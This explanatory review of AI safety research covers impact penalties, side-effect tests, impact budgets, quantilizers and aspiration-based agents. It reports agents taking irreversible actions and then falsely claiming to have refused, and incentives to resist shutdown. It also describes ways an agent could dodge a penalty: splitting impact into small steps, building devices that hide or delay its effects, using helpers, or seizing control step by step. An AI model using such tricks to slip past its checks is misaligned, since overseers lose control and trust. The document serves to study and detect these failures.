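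Krakovna and colleagues later proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete. In the server job, the agent would then return the servers but keep the results. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the results might also outweigh the penalty for other harm. The agent would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it continues to receive reward after the job is done. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion.

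Their own suggestion is to use a map of causes and effects to separate the consequences of finishing the task from everything else the agent changed. The agent could then undo only those other changes. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a single goal. For the server job, a company can include returning the servers in the task, but it has to think of that itself.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid creating or removing cells, and a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents the test as a way to measure progress on side effects, which it calls a large and unsolved problem.

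*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent was rewarded for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns did not affect its reward, and the side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The agent had only one auxiliary goal. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without the penalty.

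| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. The best result came from the easy building task, the only one on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. In further tests on different levels of that task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects, a smaller improvement than the one in the table.

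The same experiments also tested a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty limited side effects as well as AUP or better, but the agent usually earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing, because a starting-state baseline also penalises changes the agent didn't cause.

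Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must lower task performance. On two of the four tasks, however, the penalty improved performance, perhaps because it happened to guide learning. It couldn't help an agent that already plays perfectly, since a penalty can never raise the best possible task reward. The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects rose but stayed below those of the unpenalised agent, and under the strongest penalties the agent stopped moving.

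### Can the measure ignore human values?

AUP with random goals contains no information about what people care about, which is much of its appeal. In a passage quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah doubts that a measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do something useful. Shah says that work on impact measures aims at the first two and barely addresses the third.

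In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces more waste, but only harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Raising the penalty weight λ eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, and lowering it permits more waste. Neither change makes the AI prefer the reaction that produces oxygen, because the penalty depends on the amount of waste and ignores its toxicity.

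A second difficulty is that every action changes an enormous number of things. Turning on a computer warms the air, which alters the weather months later, and so changes whom people meet and which children they have. If a measure counts all these effects, every action has a huge impact and the penalty can't separate good plans from bad ones. If it instead ignores effects that nobody can predict, the agent could do harm through those effects without being penalised.

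Replying in the same discussion, Victoria Krakovna concedes that probably no measure can be both useful and truly free of values. She thinks this matters less than whether a good measure is easier to build than a full account of human values, which it may well be. She cites a method that uses the state of the world before the agent acts to infer what people want to preserve. For example, if a room full of people still contains an intact vase, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

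Naiff and Goel give further reasons to expect the task to be easier. A measure of impact can err towards caution, so it needn't be exact about very large changes as long as it rates them as large. It can also use proxies for the changes that matter. Even for someone who doesn't care about the Moon, its disappearance would be good evidence that something terrible had happened. People also agree more about what is important than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. A designer could therefore ask many people how large a change is and use the highest answer.

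These replies are good reasons to keep working on impact measures, but they leave the measures dependent on human judgement. The successes with random goals depended on it too, because someone had already decided what to put in the grids. The objection is weaker for an agent confined to a cloud account, where the provider's records already list servers, files and permissions rather than air molecules. Even there, somebody has to tell the agent that the only copy of the payroll matters more than a temporary file of the same size.

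### Tests on language-model agents

Most of this work predates the wide use of language-model agents. Most of the posts listed in LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* date from 2018 to 2021. Recent studies examine side effects again, and usually a person or a program specifies which changes are acceptable.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then checked each run's log and flagged every other change except routine bookkeeping. For example, an agent that answers a customer's email as asked fails if it also comments on a linked internal ticket.

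The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the task's goal. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agents should have asked a question before changing anything but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On clearly specified tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen completed only slightly more tasks than Gemini. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the rates may be out of date.

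This check also limits individual actions without counting repeats. The paper's formula compares the set of distinct changes with the authorised list, so a repeated change counts only once. An agent that sent the same authorised reply to the same message fifty times would pass. To limit repetition, a company would also have to record how many times the agent may make each change.

An agent's own account cannot replace such a log. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

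*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures side effects but doesn't test an impact penalty. The closest recent test of one is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapted AUP's penalty to use the judgements of weaker models. The adapted penalty substantially reduced a language model's ethical violations in a text adventure game without lowering its reward.

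Training with penalties can also produce an agent that does nothing. In the server job, an agent that rents nothing would cause no side effects. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty without a task reward ended with no successes in any run. Adding the penalty to a task reward wasn't reliable either. To get agents that consistently finished the task and broke few rules, the researchers also had to give credit for following the rules and supply examples of compliant behaviour.

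### Resource gathering

None of these experiments directly measured whether a penalty stops an agent from gathering resources. The grids contained boxes, vases and sushi, but nothing an agent could accumulate. SafeLife's side-effect score counted only disturbed green cells. The office tasks tracked unauthorised changes, and the text game tracked ethical violations.

The off-switch tests come closest, since an agent that stays on keeps its ability to act. They show that, in a very simple world, penalising gains can remove a reason for an agent to resist being switched off. The argument that AUP would also discourage an agent from renting 10,000 servers is based on the formula, which penalises added ability. Turner (2022), in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that the thesis offers no approach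 that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

Researchers could test the penalty directly by giving an agent a job that needs 20 servers, letting it rent as many as it likes without losing reward, and recording the highest number it holds with and without the penalty. They would also need to count servers rented by any helpers, and check whether the agent finishes the job and returns the servers afterwards.

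## Making an impact penalty hold over many small actions

Suppose a cloud account holds 100 equally important datasets, and an agent that needs disk space deletes them one at a time. Each deletion permanently removes 1% of what people could originally do with the account. A 2% ceiling on the impact of any one action would let the agent delete all 100 datasets, while a total budget of 20% would stop it after 20. The designer of an impact penalty therefore has to decide how small impacts add up. Otherwise the penalty can miss a large total impact, just as a price check on each server rental can miss a large total bill.

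### Three ways of adding up impact

A designer can measure the impact of the largest single step, the sum of the impacts of every step, or how far the world has moved from where it started. The table applies all three measures to four patterns of behaviour. The sum also counts restoring a dataset as a change, as AUP does.

| What the agent does | Largest step | Sum of steps | Final distance from the start |
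|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes 100 datasets, one at a time | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes one dataset offline and restores it, 50 times | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Deletes 15 datasets in one action | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Takes 30 datasets offline for a day, then restores them | 30% | 60% | 0% |

A 2% limit on each step allows the agent to delete everything in small steps. A 20% limit on the sum across steps prevents that, but it also stops the repeated offline work, which may be routine maintenance. A 20% limit on the final distance allows the maintenance but doesn't count the day when people couldn't use 30 datasets.

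Measuring the distance at every step would detect that outage. But if the designer subtracts the distance each time, the agent is penalized for a deletion at every step that it lasts. In a run of 100 steps, a deletion at the first step adds 100 times as much to the total penalty as the same deletion at the last, so the agent has a reason to delay its damage until the end.

Adding up penalties doesn't by itself cap the total impact. As with a fixed penalty per server, the agent will keep deleting if the reward for each deletion exceeds the penalty. The sum can also miss very small changes. If the measure doesn't detect changes below 0.5%, an agent that deletes all the data in 250 pieces of 0.4% each has a measured total impact of zero.

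*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) uses the term "cumulative sum violation" for cases where each action complies with the rules but the total does not. The fix is to add a rule that covers the total.

### Turner's impact unit and impact budget

Turner's first version of AUP, posted online in 2018, turns the sum into a budget. The agent's utility u for a plan lies between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks plans by

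u′(plan) = u(plan) − [Penalty(a₁) + … + Penalty(aₙ)] / (N × unit)

The unit is the impact of a very small reference action. Turner suggests a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent's impact budget is N of these units. If a plan's penalties add up to more than the budget, the plan scores below zero even if it fully achieves the agent's goal. Doing nothing carries no penalty and never scores below zero, so the agent prefers it to any plan that exceeds the budget.

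Suppose the unit is 0.1% and N is 200. The budget is then 20%, and each deletion lowers the score by 0.05. If the agent can reach a utility of 1 by deleting 15 datasets, the plan scores 0.25 and the agent goes ahead. If it needs to delete 21, it does nothing. The agent also rejects a plan within the budget if the plan's utility is smaller than its penalty. For example, a plan with 15 deletions and a utility of 0.7 scores −0.05.

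To find the penalty for an action, the agent compares stopping just before it with stopping just after it. In both cases it imagines staying idle until the end of the plan. Let Q₀ be its ability to pursue some auxiliary goal if it never starts the plan, Q₁ its ability if it stops after the first action, and so on. Then

|Q₀ − Q₁| + |Q₁ − Q₂| + … + |Qₙ₋₁ − Qₙ| ≥ |Q₀ − Qₙ|

The penalties add up to at least the change made by the whole plan, so the agent can't lower its total penalty by splitting a large action into small ones. Turner's formula also computes an immediate penalty, which compares each action with a one-step pause, and uses the larger of the two penalties.

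The agent keeps making new plans, though, and each would start with a full budget. In Turner's example, pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the agent expects it to bring 0.5 in utility. Any one plan contains only a few presses, but if they keep failing, the agent replans and presses forever. To prevent this, Turner adds all past penalties to any plan that involves acting, but not to the plan of doing nothing. The agent then stops by the tenth press, when its past penalties reach 1. This would also end a retry loop, if failed attempts count as impact.

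### When the unit is wrong

Any error in the unit changes the budget by the same factor.

| Measured unit | Budget with N = 200 | Deletions within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1% | 200% | all 100 |

A unit that is too large is more dangerous than one that is too small, and the agent has a reason to inflate it, for example by making the paperclip device wasteful. Turner therefore gives a penalty of 1.01, enough to rule out any plan, to every action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The agent also measures the unit again at each step and uses the smallest non-zero value it has measured. This is cautious, but it makes underestimates permanent. After one mistaken reading of 0.01%, the agent has a budget of only two deletions and may never finish its job. If the unit comes out as zero, every action gets the 1.01 penalty and the agent stops.

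Even a correct unit may leave the agent unable to do useful work. A commenter on the proposal imagined that people accept the paperclip device, but that any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Being switched off greatly changes what the agent can achieve, so every useful action would count as many paperclips' worth of impact. The commenter added that a measure could forbid everything by always returning 1.01 and still meet all but one of Turner's requirements for a good impact measure. Turner proposes starting with a small N and raising it until the agent is useful, but concedes that nobody knows which new plans a larger N allows until they try it.

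### A 100-step plan with no penalty at any step

Another commenter imagined an agent that can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps and would do so first whatever its goal. The immediate penalty is already weak in this case. Suppose control is worth V for every auxiliary goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.996, as in the off-switch example. When the agent is k steps from control, its position is worth γ^k × V. Each step brings control one step closer, which adds at most 0.4% of V, so a 2% ceiling never stops the agent. Over the whole plan, the gains add up to

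(1 − γ^100) × V ≈ 0.33V

A budget of 20% of V therefore runs out after 65 steps. It does not protect against a more patient agent. With γ at 0.9999, all 100 steps add up to only 1% of V, because control 100 steps away is already worth almost as much to the agent as control now.

The commenter then showed how the agent could avoid even these small penalties. The agent first builds a device that watches it for 100 steps and then delays it by one step, unless it has paused during that time. The agent now gains control after 101 steps whether it pauses once or is delayed by the device. Acting and pausing therefore lead to the same result at each of the 100 steps, so the immediate penalty is always zero. Turner agreed that this trick avoids the immediate penalty.

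Turner replied that it does not avoid the long-term penalty. To calculate this penalty, the agent imagines staying idle after each part of the plan. It would gain control if it had completed the plan, but not if it had stopped early. By the inequality above, the penalties must add up to at least the difference between these two cases.

The commenter answered with a second device, which waits until the agent goes idle for good and then undoes everything the agent has done. Whenever the agent imagines stopping, it now predicts that the device will restore the world, so the long-term penalty is small as well. But the agent never actually stops, so the device never runs. Turner objected that the clean-up would use energy and have its own impact, and that such a powerful device would be hard to build. The commenter thought the device could save enough energy elsewhere to compensate, and that building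 it might be as easy as copying the agent and changing the copy's goal.

Turner's other defence is a rule called intent verification, which gives the 1.01 penalty to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects of achieving its own goal. The rule would forbid both devices, since they only help the agent avoid penalties. But the commenter argued that it would also forbid useful work. Suppose making a paperclip takes five actions, and the agent's best plan after any action is to seize control. The agent would abandon the clip after the first action, so that action doesn't improve its prospects and the rule blocks it. Steps towards control do improve its prospects, so the rule allows them. Turner accepted that the rule blocks some harmless actions and hoped tuning could fix this, but he and the commenter did not reach agreement.

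The objection defeats any penalty that only compares each action with a one-step pause. A penalty works better if it compares the agent's position with the world in which the agent did nothing from the start. Whichever device it builds, an agent that has gained control is 100 steps ahead of one that did nothing, a difference of 33% of V when γ is 0.996. For a very patient agent, the difference is again tiny. The designer then has to measure what the agent actually holds, such as servers, passwords and permissions, because the agent could have acquired them all along.

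### Effects that arrive late

The idle simulations that Krakovna and colleagues use to catch delayed effects cover only a limited period, and Naiff and Goel point out that the penalty doesn't count any impact after that. Suppose each server is free for 30 days and then costs $2 an hour. A 14-day simulation would show no cost for renting 100 servers, but the company would pay $4,800 a day once the free period ended.

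An agent could also delay its impact on purpose. Turner's 2018 budget covers a long period called an epoch, for example 100 years, after which past penalties reset. Turner notes that the agent could arrange for its impact to arrive after the epoch, and that the penalty covers less and less of the future as the end approaches. The agent showed a milder form of waiting in one of Turner's grid tests, where it had to cross a dog's path. Stopping in the path would have harmed the dog, so the agent waited until near the end of its plan, when an imagined stop no longer carried a penalty.

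Lindner and colleagues object that, even in a longer simulation, the agent does nothing after its action. If it jumps, it can't prepare to land, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. This would be fairer to unfinished work, but it would let an agent avoid a penalty now by planning a clean-up that it may later abandon.

Under stepwise inaction, the agent also has no reason to close the front door in the earlier example. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore recommends inaction from the start as the baseline, despite the risk that the agent undoes its finished work. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise baseline in which the agent has been idle for a fixed number of steps. This would give the agent a reason to undo temporary changes within that period, but the penalty would still miss effects that arrive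 later.

### Helpers and successors

Turner argued in 2018 that an impact penalty needs no special rule for successors. The penalty doesn't depend on who causes a change, so an agent that creates a high-impact successor should incur about the same penalty as if it were high-impact itself. This is plausible for a helper that obeys the agent, because such a helper increases what the agent can achieve.

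The attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty fails for a helper that the agent doesn't control. Armstrong examines the problem on a small grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The measure there compares how hard it would be for the agent to get a robot onto a red button with how hard it would be in the baseline. Such a measure tracks only the agent's own ability. If a helper rents 10,000 servers and refuses to share them, the agent can do no more than before, so AUP may register no impact. A helper could also restrict the agent just enough to cancel an increase in the agent's ability.

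A designer can close this gap by measuring the combined abilities of everything the agent started, or by counting resources directly. For example, the company can trace each cloud server to the run that led to its rental, whichever account rented it.

### Many agents with separate budgets

Five agents, each with a budget of 20%, can together delete all 100 datasets without any agent exceeding its budget. Each agent's baseline includes what the others do, so no agent's penalty reflects the total.

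Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared account that checks every action by any agent before it takes effect. In their example of fifty purchasing agents, checking each order separately let the agents overdraw the firm's limit by a factor of 2.4, while the shared account kept them within it. The checks can't depend on what the agents declare, because a compromised tool could split an order or misreport its type. The agents' orders also can't be treated as independent. If each agent had a 5% chance of placing a $50,000 order on a given day, the average total would be $125,000, half the firm's limit, but the price jump in the example triggers all fifty orders at once.

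A shared total can still fail if the software checks it too early, which *Compositional Policy Violations* calls threshold laundering. For example, two agents may both see a total of 18% and each add 2%, bringing it to 22%. The paper proposes checking the total again once the actions have taken effect. For irreversible actions, such as deletions, the software should also reserve each agent's share beforehand.

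### How strong the penalty should be

Turner returned to the size of the budget under an online name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compares two rules that both use a number R, with a higher R allowing more impact. If I is a plan's total impact, the constrained rule picks the plan with the highest utility among those with I ≤ R. The scaled rule picks the plan with the highest u − I/R, so R is the inverse of the penalty strength λ. Under the scaled rule, the agent switches from plan a to a more useful, higher-impact plan b when R passes

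(I_b − I_a) / (u_b − u_a)

The table gives an invented example for the server job.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Constrained rule picks it from | Scaled rule picks it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 20 servers | 0.6 | 1 | R = 1 | R = 1.7 |
| Rent 25 servers | 0.9 | 2 | R = 2 | R = 3.3 |
| Take over the data centre | 1 | 20 | R = 20 | R = 180 |

With a high enough R, both rules produce an ordinary maximiser. As R rises, the constraint eventually allows every plan, and I/R shrinks until only utility affects the agent's choice, so the agent takes over the data centre.

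The scaled rule has a much wider safe range here because the takeover adds only 0.1 to the agent's utility. If the only acceptable plan had a utility of 0.2 and an impact of 2, an agent under the scaled rule would pick that plan from R = 10 and the takeover from R = 22.5. The constrained rule would have the wider safe range, from R = 2 to R = 20. A commenter preferred a constraint for a similar reason, imagining a plan with enormous impact and even larger utility. TurnTrout replied that utility can't exceed 1, which rules out the commenter's case but not the one above.

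The post's main safety result estimates the safe range for R without requiring a list of every plan. It uses the highest impact of any acceptable plan (I_ok), the lowest impact of any catastrophe (I_cat), and the highest and lowest utilities of the acceptable plans (u_high and u_low). When utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent picks an acceptable plan by the time R reaches I_ok/(u_high − u_low), and cannot pick a catastrophe before R reaches (I_cat − I_ok)/(1 − u_low). If renting 20 or 25 servers is acceptable, the estimated range is 6.7 to 45, well inside the true range of 1.7 to 180.

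TurnTrout calls the range α-buffered if the second bound is at least 1 + α times the first. In one example from the post, catastrophes have ten times the impact of acceptable plans, and the acceptable plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. The second bound is then 4.5 times the first. TurnTrout calls this 4.5-buffering, but by the post's definition α is 3.5.

This ratio also shows how quickly a designer can safely loosen the limit. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in fixed steps can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In the example where the safe range of R is 10 to 22.5, λ has to be between 0.044 and 0.1. A designer who lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.2 goes from 0.2 to zero and misses that range. Doubling R from 1 gives 2, 4, 8 and then 16, which is within the safe range. The designer must then recognise that the agent's plan is acceptable and stop raising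 R.

The result does not specify a starting value for R. TurnTrout notes that R = 1 might already be too high, and suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the measure gives every catastrophe a high total impact. If the measure scores seizing control as zero at each of 100 steps, the total is zero, and the agent would seize control at any R. Discounting can also hide impact. TurnTrout applies the result to reinforcement learning by adding up discounted penalties, so with γ at 0.99, an impact at step 1,000 counts for about 0.004% of its size. The result also assumes that the agent chooses plans by the formula, which training may not achieve.

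### Signs that an agent is spreading or moving its impact

A company can test whether an agent is splitting a large impact across many small actions by halving the ceiling on each action's impact. If the agent then takes about twice as many actions and the total impact stays the same, the ceiling isn't limiting the total.

The company should also record the sum of the steps and the distance from the start. If the distance is large and the sum is small, the measure is missing something at each step, such as changes too small to register or the effect of a device like the commenter's. If the sum is large and the distance is near zero, the agent may be repeatedly doing and undoing the same work.

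Bursts of activity just before or after a budget resets are another warning sign, as are scheduled jobs that the task doesn't need. To catch late effects, the company can keep the test environment running after the agent finishes, for several times the period the penalty's simulation covers.

Some runs should also include real pauses at random times, long enough for the agent to count as idle. If deleted files reappear or extra servers shut down only during these pauses, the agent may have built something that hides its impact from the penalty.

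The company can find impact that has moved elsewhere by comparing the agent's own record with the provider's full bill and with a list of every account, program and helper created during the run. If adding the penalty lowers the agent's recorded impact but not the bill, helpers or other accounts are probably doing the renting. The company should also give the same urgent task to many copies of the agent at once and measure their combined effect.

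## Limiting how hard the agent optimises across repeated choices

An agent under an impact penalty still searches for the plan with the highest score. If the penalty misses one kind of harm, a thorough search is likely to find a plan that causes it. A designer can instead limit the search, so that the agent settles for a good plan and a mistake in the score matters less.

### How a quantilizer chooses

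In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options drawn from a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. For the server job, the company could base the distribution on its records of what engineers rented for similar jobs.

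Suppose q is 0.1. The agent ranks the engineers' plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans that together account for 10% of the engineers' choices. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to how often the engineers chose it. In the table, each server has a 5% chance of failing, the utility function leaves out the price, and one in 10,000 engineers mistakenly orders 10,000 servers.

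| Plan | Utility | Engineers | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 servers | 90.5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 23 servers | 97.4 | 31.99% | 19.9% | 0% |
| 24 servers | 99.4 | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| 10,000 servers | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

The mistaken order costs $20,000 an hour. Averaged over all jobs, its cost is $2 an hour for the engineers, $20 for the quantilizer and $20,000 for the maximiser.

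The factor of ten holds for any harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept options have a total probability of q, so scaling them up to 100% multiplies each by 1/q, and P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is zero or positive,

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. No other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility, because a rule that gave an action a more probability than γ(a)/q would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. So the best rule gives the highest-utility actions exactly that probability.

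### What happens over several decisions

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and concludes that the choice is very likely safe. That is true of one choice, but someone who takes a random apple from each of 1,000 heaps, each with one rotten apple in 1,000, has a 63% chance of getting at least one rotten apple.

Quantilizing each decision separately is worse when the decisions are linked. Suppose the agent decides how many servers to rent, how large they should be and how long to keep them. For each decision, one engineer in ten picks an extravagant option, independently of the other decisions, and the company runs out of money only if all three are extravagant. When engineers decide, that happens once in 1,000 jobs. If the agent's utility function favours the extravagant options and it quantilizes each decision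 separately with q at 0.1, it picks all three every time. Each decision can multiply the probability of running out of money by 10, so the bound on the cost rises from 10 to 1,000 times that of the trusted distribution.

The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over whole plans. A plan with three extravagant choices has a probability of 0.1% under the trusted distribution, so the agent picks it at most 1% of the time. The trusted distribution must cover whole plans, and the agent must carry out the plan it drew. If it draws again partway through, the factors multiply again.

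With n separate decisions, the bound is (1/q)^n. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need a q of 0.46 for three decisions and 0.977 for 100. With 100 decisions, it would discard only the worst 2.3% of options each time and would be little better than a copy of the engineers.

### When separate choices are safe enough

Separate choices keep the factor at 1/q under two assumptions. Earlier choices must not change the options or trusted distribution in later rounds, and the total cost must be the sum of costs that each depend on one round's action. The expected cost of each round is then at most 1/q times the trusted cost of that round, and adding up the rounds gives

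expected total cost ≤ (1/q) × trusted expected total cost

This still doesn't cap the total waste. If the engineers' choices waste $1 a round on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may waste $10 a round, or $100,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The second assumption also fails for the harms that make repetition dangerous. Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of adding a spare server in each of 100 hours, and a shared network fails once there are 30 spares. The agent's utility function favours spares. With q at 0.1, the top tenth of options in any hour is half "add a spare" and half "add nothing".

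| Who chooses, and how | Average number of spares | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | less than 1 in a quadrillion |
| Quantilizer, once for the whole plan | about 9 | less than 1 in 100 trillion |
| Quantilizer, separately each hour | 50 | over 99.99% |

The hourly quantilizer rents exactly ten times as many spares as the engineers, which the sum rule allows, and almost certainly brings down the network. The whole-plan quantilizer is safe but gets much less of what its utility function favours.

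### Carey's tests

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted.

| Task | What the designer wanted | What the agent was rewarded for | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
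| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score without trapping the ball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey collected recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (more than 3,700) and Video Pinball (380). To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recordings by the faulty reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. This is closer to choosing once among whole plans than to quantilizing every move. For comparison, Carey trained one agent to imitate all the recordings and another to maximise the faulty reward. The experiments were run with five random seeds.

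The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks, judged by what the designer wanted. The Hopper quantilizer also clearly beat a plain imitator when q was 0.01, but it improved little on the imitator at larger values of q, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. So in these tests, most of the protection came from copying people. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed a result, but quantilizing worked best on Hopper. The networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy, which may explain some of the gap between theory and results.

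These still appear to be the main published tests. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. In a 2026 reply to a reader's question, Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Developers do use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a language model produces N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Any given answer is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw, so choosing the best of ten has the same bound as q = 0.1. If an agent does this separately at every step of a long run, the factors multiply in the same way.

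### The price of the guarantee

Choosing plans at random from a trusted distribution protects against dangerous ones only if they are rare in that distribution. Random choice alone doesn't remove the agent's tendency to gather resources, as Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem implies.

A distribution can also look safe only because its large harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose half of the engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and half have a hidden cost of $1,000, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful plans rank higher, the quantilizer picks one every time. The engineers' expected cost before subtracting benefits is $500, so the quantilizer's limit is $5,000. The bound still holds, but it is no use to the company. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution unchanged keeps any guarantee.

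The factor that limits harm also limits useful work. If one trusted plan in a million would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts. Finding it reliably requires a q of about one in a million, which allows the expected harm to rise a millionfold. No value of q will get the agent to make two identical strawberries, as in Yudkowsky's problem, if nobody in the records has ever done it.

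Quantilizing by sampling also takes a lot of computing, because an agent that draws plans and scores them needs about 1,000 draws to find one in the top 0.1%. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that the gain is so small for the computing used that developers would probably do better to train a larger model for longer. They could instead ask the model to imitate very capable agents, but its actions would then come from a riskier class, possibly including those of deceptive AI systems.

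### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise anything. Users give such an agent an aspiration, a value or range that some total should reach on average. Unlike a satisficer, an agent with an aspiration of 20 to 25 servers counts 10,000 as a failure.

*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a 2024 post from the project, describes the simplest version, in which the target is a single number. Before starting, the agent works out the lowest and highest average total it could still reach from each state and after each action. At each step it then does the following:

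1. It gives each action a target, which is the current target or, if that action can't reach it, the nearest value the action can reach.
2. It picks one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach.

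In the post's example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two. It can walk there, stay at home, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving after the market closes. If it chooses randomly between walking and staying at home, it walks five times out of six and buys one pack each time. If it takes public transport, it can average anywhere from 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. Once it reaches the market, it can get from 3 to 6 apples, so its new target is a quarter of the way up that range, or 3.75. It then buys one pack three quarters of the time and two packs otherwise.

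The proof that this works starts at the end of the task and moves backwards. The random choice in step 3 preserves the average, and the rescaling in step 4 does too because it is linear. The proof requires that the agent correctly predict the probability of each result, that the target be reachable, and that the task end without returning to an earlier state.

An average target has the same weakness as an average budget. According to the post, an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could randomise between an ice age and runaway warming. The algorithm reduces such swings by keeping each action's target as close as possible to the current one. An agent with a target of one apple over two days, able to buy at most one a day, always ends up with exactly one. If it also rescaled the targets in step 1, it would end up with none or two half the time. But if the agent takes an action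 that can't reach the current target, it behaves like a maximiser or minimiser for the rest of the task.

### Several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities. For example, a company could ask for 22 to 25 servers and a bill of at most $2,000. With two quantities, the agent finds three policies whose average results form the corners of a triangle that overlaps the target region. By mixing the three policies, it can reach any point in the triangle on average. At each step, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each action can still achieve. It then mixes actions so that the average result stays inside the original region.

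The agent can freely choose one of the actions in the mix, and it gives that action as much probability as the target allows. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety. The agent could favour actions that make the total less variable, resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable. They would make actions that score better on these measures more likely to be chosen, but advise against optimising the measures outright.

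They proved that the average totals fall within the target region, under the same kinds of assumption as before. Their experiments hardly test safety, since they never tempted the agent with extra resources. For each number of quantities d from one to eight, they ran 1,000 simulations to see how many policies the agent had to try before it found a suitable set. The average number of policies was always below 2d + 1. They also show one ten-step run on a 5-by-5 grid, in which the final result landed inside the target region.

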